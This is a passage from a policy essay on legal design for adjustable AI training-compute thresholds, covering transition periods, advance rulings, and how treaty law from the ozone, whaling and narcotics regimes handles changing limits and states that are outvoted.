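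The minimum period between changes that Erben and colleagues allow for would also make a moving line more predictable. If it were six months, the line could change only once during a five-month training run, but could change three times during a project that took 18 months from first plans to finished model.

A transition period delays a change after the regulator has adopted it. Developers need one only when the line tightens, and six months would cover the longest typical training run. The AI Act allowed more time. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but providers were given two years to bring models already on the market into compliance. Two years would be far too long if the regulator had tightened the threshold because of a newly discovered danger.

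Another option is to judge each run by the threshold in force when it began. California's vetoed SB 1047 took a similar approach to its cost threshold. It would have required developers to price their computing power at market rates "at the start of training", so a later change in prices could not have brought a half-finished model under the law. With the same rule for compute, the run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would stay exempt however the threshold changed in June.

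That protects the developer's investment, but it could also exempt a model the regulator now had reason to fear. It seems better to protect a run only from duties that apply before or during training, such as advance notice. Duties that apply at release, such as testing for the new danger, would cover every model. The developer would face some extra work in August but would not lose its run.

The protection would also need an end date. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move towards continuous training, which has no clear start or finish. A developer could begin such a run the day before a stricter threshold took effect and keep updating the model under the old threshold for years. The law could prevent most of this by protecting only the compute the developer declared at the start, and for no more than six months.

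If a ban stops a run, the state could compensate the developer. Germany decided in 2011 to speed up its exit from nuclear power, and the Constitutional Court found that this was largely a reasonable limit on property, according to OGEL's *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). But the court required compensation for some investments that operators had made because parliament had extended their plants' lives months before the 2011 decision. A government that publishes projected thresholds to help companies plan might face similar claims if it then bans what it encouraged them to build.

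Advance warning helps less when a developer can't calculate its own position, as in the lower half of the table. The developer then needs an answer from someone who can. Tax authorities in many countries will give a binding ruling on a planned transaction, and an AI regulator could do the same for a planned training run. The ruling would hold as long as the developer had described its plan truthfully and kept to it. This would give the developer some of the certainty that a nuclear operator gets from a licence.

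Rulings would work best for a frontier-relative line measured by compute, because the regulator could answer from confidential records. Rulings about capability are harder to give. Erben and colleagues point out that before a model exists, its provider would find it hard to show that it poses no systemic risk. They suggest comparing its design with those of existing models. A ruling at that stage would have to depend on later test results. The AI Office's small evaluation unit might also struggle to answer many requests on time.

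### When everyone expects the line to change

Critics can argue that a fixed line is less predictable than the comparison so far has assumed, because once it is outdated, everyone expects the authorities to change it or stop enforcing it. The EU's threshold is a good example. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and saw the undecided revision as an early test of whether the EU could combine adaptability with predictability.

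A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can look up the EU's threshold, but it has to guess whether that threshold will still apply when the model is ready and whether the AI Office will ever examine the model. If a regulator can't examine every model the law covers, companies care most about which ones it will choose, and it may not announce that in advance.

The objection is largely right about reporting duties, though the old number still has some value. A company above it can comply and be safe. If the threshold later rises, the company will have wasted some money on tests, but it won't face a fine. A company below the number is less secure, since the Commission can designate its model anyway.

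The objection is much weaker for a criminal ban. A court cannot convict someone for exceeding a figure that has not been enacted, even if everybody expected it, so an outdated number still protects people from punishment.

In the Kalkar case, the Federal Constitutional Court said that the constitution may require a legislature to reconsider a policy when unforeseen developments call its basis into question. But knowing that somebody will eventually reconsider a threshold does little to help a developer plan. A developer can plan much better around a threshold that will rise fourfold next June than around one that is two years overdue for a change of unknown size.

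## Does a state remain bound by a line it did not agree to?

A new domestic threshold binds a developer that opposed it, but a treaty binds states only because they agreed to it. The main statement of the rules for making and changing treaties is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), whose preamble calls free consent a universally recognised principle. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

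A state might ratify a limit of 10^24 FLOP that a treaty body later lowers to 10^23. Whether the state has agreed to the new limit depends on what the treaty says about changes and on how much a government can agree to in advance.

### Changing a treaty that has no special procedure

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, but the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. The original treaty still governs relations between that party and the others.

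This protects a lone objector against a looser limit as well as a stricter one. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and every party but one ratifies an amendment raising the limit to 10^25. The states that ratified it still owe the objector the old limit, and any run above 10^24 would breach that obligation even if all the other parties allowed it. On paper, one state can therefore hold all the others to the original limit.

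Article 41 lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. Ten states could use it to adopt a stricter limit of 10^23 among themselves, but not to excuse one another from the limit of 10^24. According to *Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only*, a commentary on the article, governments sometimes resort to such side agreements because amending a treaty with many parties is extremely difficult.

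The rules in Articles 39 and 40 apply unless the treaty provides otherwise. Negotiators can replace them with a clause like the ozone treaty's, under which a vote can bind every party without new ratification.

### What a state accepts when it ratifies such a clause

On one reading, a state that ratifies a procedure has consented to whatever the procedure produces. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, reports but does not adopt the argument that the state knowingly joined a process that it had to expect would change its obligations. According to Churchill and Ulfstein, such processes have become common. Since the early 1970s, many environmental treaties have set up conferences of the parties with the power to make decisions, partly to develop each treaty's rules. A government that joins one today should therefore expect the rules to develop. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution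 of International Environmental Law*, likewise finds that these innovations stretch the traditional rules but do not depart significantly from the principle of consent.

On the opposing reading, a state has accepted only the changes it could foresee, and any others need its new consent. Christian Tomuschat, an international lawyer whom Helfer quotes, called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". Helfer also classes an obligation as nonconsensual if the state never accepted it specifically, even if the state accepted the procedure. His reason is mostly practical. No world police force can make an outvoted state comply, and the state is more likely to refuse a new duty it never wanted.

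The view that consent covers the procedure is the better account of the law, because an international court would very probably enforce a change adopted exactly as the treaty provides. But the objection still has force when a change goes far beyond what anyone discussed. A government that ratified an adjustable limit of 10^24 FLOP could foresee a change to 10^23, but probably not to 10^18, which a single A100 chip can perform in about an hour. Negotiators should write into the treaty how far the limit may move, because a judge would otherwise have to guess what governments had in mind.

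Treaty practice offers little evidence about outvoted states, because governments have mostly avoided outvoting one another. Helfer reports that the ozone parties had made every adjustment until then by consensus, and that nobody had tested such procedures among deeply divided states. He also cites a survey by the environmental law scholar Jutta Brunnée, who found only a handful of other environmental treaties that allow changes to similarly important rules without an opt-out, all of which require consensus.

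### A treaty decision in an American court

Even if a change binds a country internationally, its courts may not enforce it. The best-known American example is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which arose from the dispute over methyl bromide.

The ozone treaty allowed critical uses to continue after the 2005 phase-out, to the extent that the parties later agreed. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, with 7,659 tonnes from new production and imports and 1,283 tonnes from existing stocks. They also said that each country should take account of its available stocks and take all feasible steps to reduce its use.

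The EPA then permitted the full 7,659 tonnes, although the court record suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the year's whole exemption. It also let users without a critical need draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had broken the conditions in the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which permits exemptions only as far as they are consistent with the ozone treaty.

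The court ruled for the EPA. It called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", because the parties had promised to settle the details later and the treaty itself contained no conditions to enforce. The judges compared it to a hypothetical treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, nobody would think they had changed American law. The other ozone parties had not begun the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States, and the court took this as a sign that they regarded their decisions as political commitments.

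The court also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were enforceable law, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. According to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), this suggestion attracted much of the attention at the time. The American Journal of International Law's case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, calls it dicta, meaning remarks that the result did not depend on.

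The ruling left the status of formal adjustments open. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had defined the ozone treaty to include any adjustments its parties adopted. A court might therefore enforce an adjustment even though it would not enforce an exemption decision. But the constitutional worry is at least as serious for adjustments, because Congress would have told the EPA in advance to obey limits that no legislator had seen.

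Congress had already guarded against this for methyl bromide by telling the EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no stricter one. If the parties had later adopted an earlier end date, the change could have bound the United States while the EPA lacked the power to carry it out under that provision. A country cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but other governments would have had to complain through diplomacy because American courts would not have helped them.

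An AI treaty therefore needs matching domestic law in every country with large data centres. American drug law offers a model. It requires the Attorney General to control a drug when the country's treaty obligations call for it, so an American official issues the binding order. A statute could likewise require an official to adopt a treaty's compute limit, within a range Congress had approved.

### Opting out of the whaling moratorium

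The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, lets its commission change catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change unless it later withdraws its objection.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to cut catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. They stayed in the treaty and kept their votes, but the zero limits did not bind them. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did so later, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

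The whaling states had a serious argument that they had never consented to a moratorium. According to its preamble, the convention aims to conserve whales and so allow the whaling industry to develop in an orderly way, which is hard to reconcile with closing the industry down. Defenders of the moratorium could reply that a power to set catch limits includes the power to set them at zero. The opt-out allowed both sides to stay in the treaty without resolving the dispute.

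Iceland missed its chance to object to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, left the whaling treaty in 1992, and rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Japan lost a 2018 vote to resume commercial whaling, 41 to 27, and left the treaty the following year.

The moratorium still saved many whales because most countries obeyed it, and even partial compliance reduced the number killed. An AI limit with the same opt-out would fail if the objector were one of the two or three states able to train the model the others feared.

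### Drug schedules by majority vote

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 has no such opt-out. The World Health Organization recommends how strictly to control a drug, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides by a majority of the members that vote. The commission has 53 member states, but its decisions bind all 180-plus parties to the treaty. A party that disagrees can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the council's ruling is final.

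In December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from the treaty's strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. More than a hundred parties to the treaty had no vote. The decision caused little trouble, partly because cannabis remained under the treaty's main controls. The treaty also lets countries have stricter laws, so a government that voted against the change could keep treating cannabis as before.

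States protected their consent more strongly when their own industries had more to lose. The 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances covers many drugs that pharmaceutical companies make, such as sedatives and stimulants. It requires two-thirds of the commission's members to approve a change, and in exceptional circumstances it lets a party apply only a reduced set of controls.

### Losing freedom and losing protection

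The countries outvoted on cannabis lost nothing, but countries outvoted on raising an AI limit would lose protection. Suppose a treaty body raises the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. A country without large data centres can keep its own ban at 10^24, but that does not protect it from a dangerous model trained elsewhere. It may have accepted inspections, or given up plans for its own AI industry, in exchange for that protection.

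A state with leading AI companies worries about a cut in the limit, because a cut reduces its freedom. The law of consent deals mainly with this complaint, since a cut imposes a new duty and a rise technically does not. An opt-out has the same bias. A state with AI companies could use it to escape a cut, but if a state without them objected to a rise, the objection would only keep that state's own limit where it was.

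Negotiators therefore have to protect two kinds of state, and most devices help one more than the other.

If states ratify a range, such as 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP with 10^24 as the starting limit, no party can face a stricter or laxer ban than it approved. But a government may ratify the range assuming that the limit will never get near the bottom, and if it does, people at home may reasonably feel that they never agreed to it. A cap on each change would help, especially together with a right to leave. If the treaty body could cut the limit by no more than a factor of three a year, and a state could leave on twelve months' notice, a state that gave notice as soon as it lost a vote would be gone before a further cut could take effect. Starting from 10^24, the strictest limit it would have to obey against its will is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

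Requiring the consent of the leading AI states would protect the countries with most to lose from a cut in the threshold. Certain amendments to the International Monetary Fund's charter need three-fifths of its members with 85 percent of the votes, as Helfer notes, and the United States can block them on its own because it holds about 16 percent. Amending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, among others, and no amendment has ever passed. An AI treaty could name the states with a veto, but the list would go out of date. It could instead give a veto to any party with more than, say, 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, though that would reward states for building data centres.

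A veto over cuts could also let a leading state keep the limit high enough to train a model that alarmed the others. The remaining parties could adopt a stricter limit among themselves, but it would not bind the state training the model.

That veto does not protect a country with no AI industry, because the leading states might all want to raise the limit. Requiring a larger majority to loosen the limit than to tighten it would help such a country. In a treaty with 120 parties, lowering the limit might need two-thirds of them, or 80 votes, and raising it above its original level four-fifths, or 96. Any 25 states could then block the increase. This is weaker protection than the Vienna Convention's default, under which a single holdout could in principle block it, but it would let the parties correct a limit that had proved far too strict.

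The higher majority should not apply to undoing a cut. Otherwise a frightening incident could lead to a quick cut that 25 states could then block from ever being reversed, and a country with AI companies would have good reason to fear joining. Whaling states face a similar problem, since lifting the moratorium takes the same three-quarters majority that imposed it. An AI treaty could let each cut expire after two years unless the parties renewed it by the same majority that approved it.

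### Leaving with notice

The right to leave a treaty is the oldest and most familiar protection for consent. Helfer (2005) finds in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses are pervasive. A state that could leave after losing a vote, and chose not to, has at least grudgingly accepted the new limit.

However, states are often unwilling to leave a treaty that also brings them large benefits, and a small minority usually has no hope of renegotiating it. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer therefore expects states that want to avoid an unwelcome rule to break it more often than they withdraw. He cites the economist Scott Barrett on the former Soviet countries, which could not cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals on time in the early 1990s. Leaving the ozone treaty would have made them worse off, and the other parties refused to renegotiate, so non-compliance looked attractive.

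A secret violation is the worst outcome for an AI limit, because other states might learn of the training run only after the model existed. That is a good reason not to make withdrawal too hard. A state that withdraws openly on twelve months' notice, with inspectors present until the last day, gives the others a year to bargain or prepare. Most large training runs take two to six months, so if the notice period were much shorter, the others would have little time to respond once the state could legally begin training. Withdrawal would not excuse earlier violations.

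An AI treaty should also forbid reservations to its training limit, so that states can't leave and rejoin on better terms. Bolivia left the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 2012 and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation allowing its people to chew coca leaf. Iceland had earlier done much the same with whaling.

### Whether great powers would accept any of this

A sceptic can argue that these designs are irrelevant, because no great power will let other states decide how capable its AI systems may be. The United States and China would each suspect the other of training in secret and want to be free to respond at once. Twelve months' notice is a long wait if a rival has already broken the limit. A range does not help a government that rejects its lower end, and a higher majority for loosening would let a coalition of weaker states keep a stronger one from catching up.

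Past lawmaking without consent offers some support. In September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council required all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Helfer recounts that it took the main rules from a convention that only four states had then ratified. The requirement bound states that had not agreed to it, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each have vetoed it.

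Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, studied competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that international law still rested mostly on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed international law through informal arrangements and unilateral action, often dominated by powerful states. On AI, two leading powers could similarly agree on a limit and impose it on other countries by controlling the supply of chips. Smaller countries would then have less say than in a treaty body that could outvote them.

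Great powers have accepted procedures without a veto when less was at stake. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Single Convention, and in each a majority can overrule them on some matters. Whether they would accept the same for AI depends heavily on what they think they would gain from a large training run. Helfer distinguishes problems in which a state wants to comply as long as the others do from those in which it gains by cheating whatever the others do. An AI limit is closer to the first kind if leaders believe that a more powerful model might escape anyone's control, and most of them would then want reliable inspections more than a veto. But if they believe that the model would give its owner a decisive advantage, they will want to cheat, and no voting rule will stop them.

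So the sceptic is probably right that a great power would refuse to let others outvote it on a training ban, at least at first. It is less likely to refuse a treaty that gives it a veto over cuts and a right to leave, since great powers have signed many treaties with one or both. Such a treaty could still change its limit faster than an ordinary one. If the United States and China agreed on a cut within the ratified range, the American president would not need to win 67 votes in the Senate again. A government with a veto could still block any cut, but its legislature would have consented only once, when it approved the range.
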